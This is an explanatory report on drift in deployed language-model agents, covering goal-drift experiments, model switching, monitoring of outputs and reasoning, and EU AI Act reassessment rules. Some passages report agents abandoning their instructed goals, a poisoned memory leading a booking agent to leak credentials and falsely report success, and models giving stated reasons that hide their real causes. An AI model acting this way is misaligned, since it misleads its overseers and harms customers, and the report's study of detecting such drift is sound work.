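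To find the cause, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, so that the original instructions were just as far back. Most drift scores fell substantially, so distance alone was not the main cause. Next they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that the models were imitating the pattern of their earlier behaviour. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

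They also asked each agent to state its goal at the end. The answers largely matched the agents' behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. In this experiment, these answers would have helped an auditor find drift.

### Taking over another model's work

These models are now old. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer ones. They scored drift at each step as the share of misaligned stocks in the portfolio, so an agent could bring its score back to zero by correcting its portfolio. Under pressure alone, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters.

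The results changed when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted over 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its behaviour and generally moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently corrected the portfolio over the next ten quarters. In a harder version of the test, with a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others again invested new money correctly but failed to sell the holdings they had inherited.

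The test of takeover under pressure used a single GPT-4o mini run, with ten repetitions for each new model, so the ranking of models is uncertain. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over under pressure there. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task may have made recovery easier. They also found no quick way to screen models for their tendency to inherit drift. Qwen3-235B usually obeyed its system prompt when a user directly contradicted it, but it was among the models most likely to inherit drift.

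Suppose a company replaces the model behind its invoice agent halfway through a batch of 400 invoices, after the old model has stopped checking delivery notes. The new model passed every test in fresh conversations, but it now reads a history of 150 payments made without that check and may skip it too. If it does, the agent's behaviour won't change at the swap, so a control chart would show nothing unusual, and an auditor might wrongly blame the new model for a habit that began with the old one.

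Inheriting another model's conversation can also help. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models. One model (A) wrote all but the last turn of a conversation and the other (B) finished it. They compared the score with that of B handling the whole conversation:

Δ(A→B) = average of [score(A→B) − score(B→B)]

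On a benchmark that adds formatting and wording requirements over three turns, switching models partway through changed scores by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest loss when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano. Part of GPT-5-nano's gain came from Claude Sonnet 4.5's better answers in the earlier turns, which counted towards the score. Of the 72 switches between different models, 18 had a significant effect at the 5% level, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

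The second model wrote only one reply in these chat tasks, so the results don't show how a tool-using agent would behave over the rest of a long job. They do support testing each pair of models separately. Khraishi and colleagues recommend that a company test a candidate model on stored histories from the old one before switching, rather than rely on scores from fresh conversations.

### Updates by the provider

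A provider's update changes the model for every new task at once. The best-known evidence is from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version had called almost every number prime and the June version almost none, so the scores did not show a loss of ability.

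The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that would run directly had dropped from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop occurred because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A company's software would have stopped working if it was built to run bare code, even though the critics were right that a change in behaviour need not mean a change in ability.

The two surveys of hosted models by Chauvin and colleagues give a rough idea of how often models change now. The first works out to about one suspected change per endpoint every two years, and the second to more than two per endpoint per year. The surveys used different methods and endpoints, and neither tested whether the changes affected business decisions.

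### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift*, by the independent researcher Abhishek Rath, reports by far the largest estimates of drift. It proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability.

| Category | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
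| Tool usage | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; values passed to tools |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

The index is a weighted sum of four category averages. Each value covers a window of 50 interactions, and an agent counts as drifting when its index is below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

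The index's weights can hide a serious problem. Suppose all 12 measures start at 0.9, and the score for human intervention then falls to zero because staff have to correct every decision. That measure has a weight of only 0.20/3, so the index falls from 0.90 to 0.84, which doesn't trigger an alarm. Three of the measures don't apply to a company with a single agent.

Rath projects that task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, and that human interventions roughly triple. He also projects how much of the fall in the index three remedies would prevent. Periodically summarising the agent's history would prevent 51.9% of it, sending work to more stable agents and resetting the drifting ones would prevent 63.0%, and adding examples of baseline behaviour to the prompt would prevent 70.4%. All three together would prevent 81.5%.

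These numbers come from 847 simulated workflows, which Rath designed to imitate systems built on GPT-4 and two Claude models, not from real agents. The simulation's assumptions determine how quickly agents deteriorate and how well the remedies work, so the results only show what follows from those assumptions. The very small p-values add no support, since simulating more workflows makes almost any difference significant. The fall in success also compares workflows that Rath sorted by their index, so it doesn't mean that an average agent loses 37 percentage points over time.

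A later legal paper nevertheless calls the study empirical. The mistake is understandable because the limitations section mentions data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months, which suggest that Rath observed real companies. The experiments on compaction also give a reason to doubt his first remedy, which involves summarising the history, the step in which agents lost their rules.

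### What a field study would have to measure

To find out how common drift is, researchers would need a random sample of agents from the customers of several vendors, including companies that have noticed no problems. Before collecting data, they would define how large a change counts as drift and how long it must last. Each agent would then process a fixed set of cases every week for a year, alongside its normal work. People would also score a random selection of each agent's live decisions without knowing which month they came from, so that a gradual change in the scorers' standards would not be mistaken for drift.

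The logs would have to record every change to the model, prompt and tools, and the agent's context before and after each compaction. Hafez and colleagues note that detecting a lost or altered message requires a record of both what one part of a system sent and what the next part received, and their own dialogue records lacked what was received. Researchers could also make known changes to some test copies of the agent, such as removing a rule, to find out how many changes their methods miss.

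Separating the causes would require an experiment within the study. Some companies, chosen at random, would keep one model version for six months while the others accepted updates as they arrived. Among agents that work in long sessions, half could start a new session each day. If the agents with fixed models and new sessions drifted as often as the rest, neither updates nor long histories could be the main cause.

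The sample would have to be fairly large. If 20 out of 100 agents drifted, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 13% to 29%. A vendor that watched 30 agents for a year and saw no drift could rule out only rates above roughly 10%. The companies most willing to take part would probably already monitor their agents carefully, so even a well-run study might underestimate how often agents drift elsewhere.

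## Whether changes in explanations reveal drift that outputs hide

An agent can keep approving the same share of requests while its reasons for approving them change. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a lending agent that consistently approves 73% of credit applications but now does so for different reasons. A test of the approval rate would miss this change, although applicants who learned the new reasons could exploit them. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore want banks to monitor an agent's reasoning as well as its decisions.

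Suppose the refund agent approves 60% of requests in both January and October, but the share of its decisions based mainly on the wording of the complaint rises from 10% to 30%. If staff identify the main reason for 100 decisions a week, they should find about 30 of this kind in October instead of 10, which gives a z-score of 6.7. The z-score for the approval rate is 0 because that rate has not changed.

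The change affects customers even though the total stays the same. Suppose half of them write angrily. In January the agent approved 61% of angry requests and 59% of calm ones, and in October it approved 70% and 50%. About 90 refunds a week shifted from calm customers to angry ones. The retailer could also have found this by splitting approvals by tone (z is about 5.8 for the angry half), but only if it already suspected that tone mattered. A count of reasons would have pointed to tone even if staff had never thought of it.

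### Two rules with the same approval rate

The cleanest example has an old rule that outputs x₁ and a new rule that outputs x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and have the same distribution. Let x₁ be 1 if a customer's photographs show damage and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if her message is angry and 0 if not. Each is 1 in 60% of requests. The old agent approves whenever there is damage, and the new one whenever the customer is angry. Both approve 60% of requests, and the requests themselves haven't changed. The Shapley values, which divide the gap between a decision and the average decision among the inputs, change completely:

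old rule: φ₁ = x₁ − 0.6, φ₂ = 0

new rule: φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = x₂ − 0.6

Mougan Navarro's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, gives a more general version in which two linear models have their coefficients swapped. He also tested a non-linear version, in which one model learned to predict x₁²x₂ and the other x₁x₂² from inputs with the same distribution. With 50,000 samples, KS tests detected a difference between the models' attributions but not between their inputs or predictions.

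The retailer could also detect this drift without explanations, by rerunning its 200 fixed cases and comparing the answers one by one. The old and new rules disagree whenever exactly one of the two facts is true, which happens in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of requests, so about 96 of the 200 decisions will differ. The same check works for the less extreme change in wording. Approvals rose by nine points among angry customers and fell by nine among calm ones, so at least 9% of decisions must have changed. That would add about 18 differences to the usual four, when ten would already be suspicious.

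Shapley values are calculated from a model's outputs, so two models that give the same output for every possible input also have the same Shapley values, as long as the method fills in missing inputs in the same way for both. Shapley values therefore can't reveal a change that no comparison of outputs could detect.

A fixed set of 200 cases can still miss a change in the agent's rule. If every case with damage has an angry message, and every case without damage has a calm one, the old and new rules will agree on all 200. Attributions would reveal the change because calculating them tests more inputs, including variants of these cases on which the rules disagree, such as the damaged grinder with a calm message. The retailer could get the same result by adding the variants to its fixed set, but it would have to know which ones to add.

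### Telling old explanations from new ones

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, developed a detector for changes in attributions. It works on conventional models that make predictions from a table of features:

1. Calculate attributions for cases from the original data that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate attributions for new cases with the same model.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from the attributions alone.
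4. Test the classifier on cases held back from its training, and calculate its AUC, the probability that it gives a random new case a higher score than a random old one.

An AUC of about 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, so there is no sign of a shift. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's coefficients indicate which features now contribute differently.

Two synthetic experiments show why attributions can be more useful than inputs for detecting drift. In one, the model predicted the product of two features, which were independent in the old data and slightly correlated in the new data. Separate KS tests on the features detected no drift, but tests on their attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. In the other, a feature that had no effect on the target shifted. A test on that input would have flagged drift, while the predictions and attributions showed no difference.

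The choice of classifier can determine whether this method detects a change. Mougan and colleagues used linear classifiers, mainly logistic regression. In the damage and anger example, each feature's average attribution is zero under both rules, because Shapley values measure departures from the average. Logistic regression relies on differences in averages, so it would find no change and its AUC would be about 0.5. A classifier based on decision trees could separate the two sets of attributions perfectly. A company that copied the original set-up could therefore miss this kind of change.

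Mougan Navarro compared the detector with seven others in two experiments. The first gradually increased the correlation between two synthetic features. The second used census data on income and gradually added people from an ethnic group absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each detector's score and the size of the shift, where 1 is the best possible value.

| Detector | Data compared | Synthetic shift | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
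|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | Attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance | Predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier | Predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| KS test | Predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of features by importance | Attributions | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Uncertainty estimate | Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Classifier | Inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
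| KS test | Inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Explanation shift was the most consistent method, but its lead over the best monitor of predictions was small. In the census experiment, a plain KS test on the inputs did slightly better. The other attribution-based method, which compares only the ranking of features, was among the weakest. These correlations don't show how soon each detector would raise an alarm or how many false alarms it would cause.

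A company couldn't copy an alarm limit from one system to another either. For the same shift and detector, the AUC ranged from 0.52 when the monitored model was a decision tree to 0.62 when it was a logistic regression.

In further tests, a model trained on Californian census data from 2014 made predictions for US states and Puerto Rico in 2018. For employment, the AUC was below 0.60 in most states but higher in Puerto Rico, where citizenship and military service accounted for much of the difference. For long commutes, Mougan and colleagues report the largest shift in Puerto Rico and name citizenship as the main feature, whereas the later thesis reports it in Kansas and emphasises place of birth, race and working hours. Staff should check such an explanation of an alarm before acting on it.

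The method also can't detect a change in the right answers when the inputs stay the same. If the retailer extends its return window but the agent keeps applying the old one, the attributions will look normal. Mougan and colleagues left open whether the method would be useful for language tasks.

### Tracing a change in predictions or performance

Two related methods start with a change in outputs or performance and look for its source. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) divides a change in a model's predictions among groups of features and cases. The framework replaces each group's new values with matching old ones and calculates how much of the change disappears, using the Shapley method to divide the total among the groups.

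The example is a model that predicts salaries from 2,000 records a day. On the second of three days, a data error changed "Springfield" to "springfield", so the model treated everyone as living in the other, lower-paid town. The method correctly traced that day's fall in predicted salaries to the location feature. An older method, which trained a classifier on the inputs, also found this error, but it identified the wrong feature as the cause when a second, unimportant feature shifted at the same time.

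If the refund agent's approval rate rose from 60% to 63%, this approach could divide the three-point increase among factors such as product type, delivery date and wording. Shanbhag and colleagues recognise that the approach has no change to explain when the rate stays at 60%, and they leave that case to future work. They describe a face-detection camera that slowly rotates because its hinge is failing. At first the model's predictions stay the same, but it relies on different parts of the image, and this shift could serve as an early warning.

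A changed explanation may also be harmless, since the camera might never rotate far enough to matter. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) notes that Amazon and Google already sell tools that monitor attributions, but that it is unclear when a change in attributions reliably signals worse performance. The paper's method matches each new case to the old case it most resembles and assumes that both have the same correct answer. It then restores the old values of some features and estimates how much performance recovers.

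They tested the method on nine datasets of images, speech and tables. On four image datasets with eight kinds of simulated damage, such as speckles on a lens, they measured how well each method's scores correlated with the performance recovered by undoing part of the damage. The correlations were 0.25 to 0.82 for their method and −0.01 to 0.32 for a simple comparison of old and new attributions. In most of these tests, then, the size of a change in attributions was almost unrelated to the harm to performance.

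The better results depend on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same. That is reasonable when a lens gets dirty, and perhaps when a customer words a complaint more angrily. It fails when the retailer starts to sell concert tickets, because no old case has a correct answer that the agent could reuse.

### When the agent itself changes

Apart from the examples with two models, all these methods hold the model fixed and vary the data, so a change in attributions must come from the new cases. An agent's attributions may also change because the provider replaced the model, a manager edited the prompt, or the memory grew. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy to the list of things that can drift.

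The retailer can instead hold the cases fixed and vary the agent. It would calculate attributions for the 200 fixed cases in January, while the old model is still available, and again in October. As with approval rates, a change in attributions that appears only in live cases would suggest that the customers have changed rather than the agent.

An agent also has no fixed list of features. The retailer could treat the photographs, delivery date, account notes and wording as four inputs, and rerun each case four times, removing or neutralising a different input each time. Including the unchanged run, that makes five runs per case, and more if the retailer repeats them to average out random variation.

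*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce this burden for one source of change, the agent's memory. The paper uses "memory drift" for a false or malicious memory that diverts a run. In its example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent leaks the customer's credentials and reports a successful booking. Neutralising the routine-looking memory prevents the leak, but a reader could not have identified that memory from the text of the memories or the agent's final report.

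Testing every memory this way takes one extra replay per memory at each action, which is too slow for live use. Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays in advance and train a smaller model to predict their results from what is known before the agent acts. A retailer could use the same approach for complaint wording. But the smaller model is trained on the old agent's behaviour, so its predictions may be wrong after the provider replaces the underlying model, which is when the retailer most needs them.

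### Reason codes, rubrics and reasoning paths

Counting reason codes is the easiest way to apply these ideas to language-model agents. The refund agent already writes a code such as WINDOW_CLOSED with each decision, and a chi-squared test can compare this week's codes with January's. The test covers all 2,000 decisions and needs no extra runs.

A company could instead count how often a language-model judge finds that the agent broke each criterion in a rubric. If the agent loses track of the case more often but makes up for it elsewhere, its success rate may stay the same while the rubric results change. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) objects that the judge may apply the rubric incorrectly or inconsistently, adding its own instability to the agent's. The paper's alternative is to represent the agent's steps in a structured form and check them with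 fixed algorithms. These checks look for drift within a single run, but a retailer could count similar patterns from month to month, such as approvals the agent gave without opening the photographs.

Narayanan and Nagaraj monitor whole reasoning texts. They convert each text from an approved period into an embedding and take the average, g, which they call the "Golden Path". They then compare it with the average of recent texts, p:

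D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

D is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction. The alarm limit comes from repeatedly drawing samples from the approved texts, with the same sample sizes as in the real comparison. The sizes need to match because when the limit came from splitting 500 approved texts in half and was used to judge averages of 100 recent ones, about 90% of the agents that hadn't changed exceeded it. If D is above the limit, a person reviews some recent reasoning. If it is more than 1.5 times the limit, the company suspends the agent.

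In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, all ten unchanged agents stayed below the limit and all seven altered ones exceeded it by a factor of at least 3.3. But the simulation used artificial vectors in place of a language model's reasoning, and they had moved the altered agents' vectors a long way in a new direction. The result therefore shows only that the calculation finds large shifts of this kind.

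The shift in the refund example might be too small for D to detect. Suppose the average embedding of reasoning about wording and the average embedding of all other reasoning both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. When the share about wording rises from 10% to 30%, D is only about 0.008, which is below the simulated limits of about 0.02 for the riskiest agents and higher for the rest. Real embeddings would have different limits, but averaging thousands of similar texts can hide a change that a count of reason codes would reveal.

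A new model version also invalidates this baseline, because the model may write differently even if it decides in the same way. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent and build a new baseline from the updated version. This is cautious, but the monitor then can't compare reasoning before and after an update, which is one of the most likely causes of change.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare explanation monitoring with output monitoring on deployed agents. This simulation is the closest, but it has no real reasoning and no output monitor to compare against.

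### When stated reasons and causes separate

Monitoring stated reasons can fail in two ways. The reasons may change while the causes of the decisions stay the same, which produces a false alarm. For example, after a manager edits the prompt so that the agent acknowledges customers' feelings, the agent might mention customers' wording in 30% of its reasons but decide every case as before. The more serious failure occurs when the causes change while the reasons stay the same. The agent might start giving angry customers more refunds but continue to cite the photographs.

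The retailer can test for both by rerunning its fixed cases, first unchanged and then with the complaints in neutral words.

| What changed | Live approval rate | Decisions on fixed cases | Stated reasons | Effect of neutral wording on fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives wording more weight and reports it | 60% | Change | Change | Grows |
| The agent mentions wording more often but decides as before | 60% | Same | Change | Same |
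| The agent gives wording more weight but cites its old reasons | 60% | Change | Same | Grows |
| More customers write angrily, and the agent is unchanged | Rises slightly | Same | May change | Same |

A monitor of stated reasons would miss the drift in the third row. The experiments with hints suggest such cases will occur, since models often followed a cue without acknowledging it, especially when it came from a tool. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) calls a correct decision with an incorrect explanation "Explanation-Decision Decoupling", and warns that it can mislead auditors and send engineers looking for the wrong fault. It proposes a check based on perturbations, similar to the reruns in the grinder case.

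*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) applies probes to the model's internal activations throughout its reasoning instead of relying on the reasons it states. The best probes combined information from the whole text and reached an AUC of 0.974, compared with about 0.70 for probes that used only the last token. A change in the probes' readings might reveal a new cause that the agent doesn't mention, but only to a company with access to the activations.

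### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could plant known changes in copies of a refund agent and measure how long each monitor takes to find them. The copies would cover each row of the table, a replaced model, new memories and no change. To produce an agent that conceals its reliance on wording, researchers could fine-tune an open-weight model, much as AuditBench planted hidden behaviours. They would adjust the changes so that the overall approval rate stayed at 60%.

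The monitors would include overall approval rates, approvals split by type of request, fixed cases compared one by one, reason codes, embedded reasoning, rubric scores and replays with one input altered. For a fair comparison, all of them need the same false-alarm rate, so researchers would tune each one on unchanged copies until it gave, say, one false alarm a year. Standard methods for setting this rate often assume a simple known distribution, which refund messages don't have. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes betting tests, similar to Li's, that compare each new observation with a calibration set.

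Each monitor should also have the same budget. With 200 extra runs a week, the retailer can rerun 200 fixed cases or replay 40 cases in five versions each. In the wording example, the fixed cases would show about 22 differences instead of four, a z-score of about 9. In the replays, wording would be the main reason in 12 of 40 cases instead of four, a z-score of about 4. Reason codes need no extra runs, and across 2,000 decisions their z-score would be about 30 if the agent reported its reasons honestly and about 0 if it concealed them.

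Judging by these figures, fixed cases are the more dependable detector. For a fair comparison, the experiment should also plant changes that affect only products missing from the fixed set, such as the concert tickets. Reason codes and replays of recent cases could find those changes.

Researchers should also record whether staff identified the planted cause after each alarm. If comparing decisions on fixed cases found every change at least as early as comparing explanations did, companies would not need explanations to detect drift, but they might still need them to find out that the 22 changed decisions were related to angry customers.

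## When a drifted agent needs a new assessment

If the refund agent changes its decision on 22 of the retailer's 200 fixed cases instead of the usual four, staff know that it has changed. They still have to decide whether January's approval covers it. The approval applies to the system as it was assessed, and an agent that has drifted far enough is arguably a different system.

The AI Act uses the concept of substantial modification to decide when a high-risk system needs a new assessment. The system is compared with the version in its initial conformity assessment, the check before release that it meets the Act's requirements. The hiring agent would need such an assessment. The refund agent probably wouldn't, but the retailer could apply the same test to it, using the retailer's own written approval as the baseline.

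### The definition in Article 3(23)

A change is a substantial modification if it meets all three of these conditions.

| Condition | Example with the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| The system changes after its release. | The vendor replaces the underlying model. |
| The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment. | The assessment covered only the old model. |
| The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose. | The new model is less accurate for applicants with career breaks, or the retailer starts using the agent to choose staff for promotion. |

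A change that the provider planned and assessed in advance doesn't require a new assessment, even if it is large. For unplanned changes, the threshold is somewhat unclear. The Article requires that the change actually affect compliance, while Recital 128, which explains the rule, refers to a change that "may affect" compliance. A vendor that followed the Article could test a new model first and reassess the agent only if the results differed, but the recital suggests reassessing whenever a difference is possible. A recital can guide the interpretation of an Article but can't override it.

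A substantially modified system counts as new under the law and needs a new conformity assessment. However, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect, according to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) cites this guidance. It was published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

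Whoever substantially modifies a system becomes the provider of the modified version, even if they bought the original from someone else. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a hiring system that the vendor had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, so the retailer would take on the provider's duties.

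CERRE also describes smaller changes that are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Whether such a change makes the retailer a provider depends largely on what the vendor assessed. If the vendor tested cut-offs between 50 and 80, it foresaw the retailer choosing 60, but if it tested only 70, that choice may make the retailer a provider.

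### Adaptation, learning and emergent drift

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al.) distinguishes three ways an agent's behaviour can change after release, and the refund agent could change in all three.

An adaptation that the provider anticipated is not a substantial modification. Suppose the agent starts checking delivery dates with the carrier's tracking service instead of the order database. If the provider listed both tools, tested them and assessed their risks, the agent is still working as designed. The same applies to looking up documents and to learning from earlier messages within a session. But a list of permitted tools doesn't cover every way of using them. For example, an agent could start escalating half as many cases to staff while using only listed tools. If the assessment relied on staff reviewing those cases, the change could affect compliance.

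Continued learning may count as a substantial modification. If the vendor retrains the agent every month on the agent's own past decisions, the next version could learn to repeat any wrongful refusals. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Without such a plan, each retraining could require a new assessment. If the retailer did the retraining itself, it could become the provider of the agent, but probably not of the underlying model. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set the threshold for becoming the model's provider at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

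Emergent drift is the hardest case. Suppose the agent keeps notes on earlier requests. In February, an employee grants a goodwill refund on day 33, and the agent records it. The agent begins to approve similar requests and treats those approvals as precedents for refunds on day 36. By October it is granting refunds on day 45, although nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the tools.

The Blue Guide's test for software changes doesn't fit gradual drift well. A modification is substantial if it alters the product's functions or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, if it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and if someone then makes the modified product available. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test was meant for separate updates. The refund agent's memory grows a little with each case, and nobody releases a new version.

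An agent could also drift into a high-risk use. With access to customers' accounts and a payment tool, the refund agent might start offering instalment plans to people it judges able to pay, which would involve assessing their creditworthiness. Under Article 25, a company becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. CERRE considers this rule a poor fit when the new purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour, because nobody chose that purpose.

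The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider specifies in its documentation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also base classification on intended purpose. Drift alone is therefore unlikely to meet the purpose criterion in Article 3(23). It is more likely to count as a substantial modification because it affects compliance.

### Whether unintended drift is a "change"

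A provider could argue that Article 3(23) covers only changes that somebody makes. The Blue Guide places the new duties on the person who carries out the modification, which assumes that somebody did, and Recital 128's examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture. On this reading, the refund agent's growing memory would never be a substantial modification, however much the agent's decisions changed.

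The text of the Act better supports the opposite reading. Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system" and doesn't require the change to be deliberate. The exemption for planned changes in systems that continue to learn also suggests that unplanned changes from learning count, since otherwise there would be little reason for the exemption.

Even on this wider reading, something in the system has to change. An agent's stored memory is arguably part of the system, so its growth could count as a change. New inputs, such as the concert tickets, may leave the agent less accurate than the Act requires, but they are hard to call a change to the system.

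Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, draws on the question in the philosophy of artefacts of when a repaired or altered object is still the same object. He describes an AI system by its function, its trustworthiness profile (the requirements it has to meet, such as accuracy and fairness) and its trustworthiness level (how well it meets them at a given time). It remains the same system only if all three stay the same.

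His example is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and adds explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. Hospital engineers also alter it. The provider says it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become useless. The clinicians are right by Ferrario's criterion, unless the original documentation had provided for these changes.

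This criterion compares the system at two dates, so it doesn't matter whether anyone caused the difference. The October refund agent could fail it just because its memory had grown. The Act is less complete because, as Ferrario notes, it gives only a sufficient condition for a new system. A substantial modification makes the system new, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the system is still the same.

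Ferrario's test would be hard to apply as written. If the level has to stay exactly the same, an agent that became more accurate would also count as a new system. The level also combines many requirements in one figure, so a gain in accuracy could hide a loss of fairness. He presents the framework as a way to make such judgments explicit, not as a tested compliance procedure.

He also notes that the Act has no test for whether two copies of a system in use at the same time are the same system, a gap that matters for agents with memory. A vendor might sell one hiring agent to twelve retailers, and each copy would then remember different applications. If one copy starts to mark down applicants with career breaks, it is unclear whether the vendor must correct the other eleven, or whether test results from one copy still apply to the rest.

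### The claim that such agents cannot be sold

Nannini and colleagues go further and argue that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. They call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". A provider must show that the agent remains within the limits of its conformity assessment. A provider that can't detect when the agent leaves those limits also can't show that human oversight works, that the agent is still accurate and robust, or that the logs and monitoring serve their purpose.

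This was wrong about the timing even when the paper appeared in April 2026, because the high-risk duties were not due to apply until that August. The Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027 for hiring agents. Elsewhere, the paper itself says the requirements apply to systems placed on the market after the applicable dates.

The claim is also less certain because the standards are unfinished. Nannini and colleagues concede that no one has yet published methods for evaluating behavioural drift in multi-agent systems, and conclude that providers of such systems can't show compliance. But an authority might accept the best tracing available, since the Commission's guidelines on the Act must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

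The argument that unintended drift isn't a "change" weakens the claim about the market less. It would mean that a drifted agent doesn't need a new conformity assessment, but the claim rests mainly on the requirements for oversight, accuracy, logging and monitoring, which apply whether or not the agent counts as a new system. A hiring agent could therefore be legally the same system and still break these requirements, and its provider would then have to correct it.

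The claim is most convincing for agents that learn or remember across sessions without anyone recording how their state changes. It is much weaker for a hiring agent that starts each application with an empty memory, runs on a fixed model and repeats the same test cases every week, because its provider could trace most changes.

### What evidence the decision needs

Logs show what an agent decided, but a provider also needs a record of the agent's state at the time. Nannini and colleagues recommend treating this runtime state as "versioned architecture" and taking snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals. Without these snapshots, nobody can tell drift from ordinary variation. They should also include the model version and the prompt, because a change in either can alter every decision.

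A provider can use the snapshots to find the source of a change. Suppose October's refund agent decides 22 of the 200 fixed cases differently from the approved answers. Restoring January's prompt alone leaves 21 differences, while restoring January's memory alone leaves five, close to the usual four. The memory is then the likely cause, and monthly snapshots would show roughly when the effect began. This answers the objection that gradual drift has no date, at least well enough for a provider to decide when it should have acted.

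The vendor can't take a complete snapshot if it rents the model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's AI developers and compliance staff. They found that builders of hiring systems struggle to get the technical information they need from model providers, before release and during use. The vendor can record the model's version name and repeat its fixed cases, but it would need a contract to guarantee notice of changes and continued access to the old version.

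The provider has to include thresholds in the initial conformity assessment. Article 3(23) depends on what the provider foresaw, and a threshold set after the provider notices drift is poor evidence that it had planned for that drift. The assessment is also the fixed baseline, so after a series of small updates the provider has to compare the latest version with the one it originally assessed.

A statistical alarm is not enough to show that the law requires a new assessment, because the changed decisions may all correct earlier mistakes. The provider therefore needs one threshold for starting an investigation and another, based on the legal requirements, for starting a reassessment. For the hiring agent, the second threshold might be a three-point fall in accuracy for any group of applicants, or any use of a tool outside the approved list.

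### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical software already approve some planned changes in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

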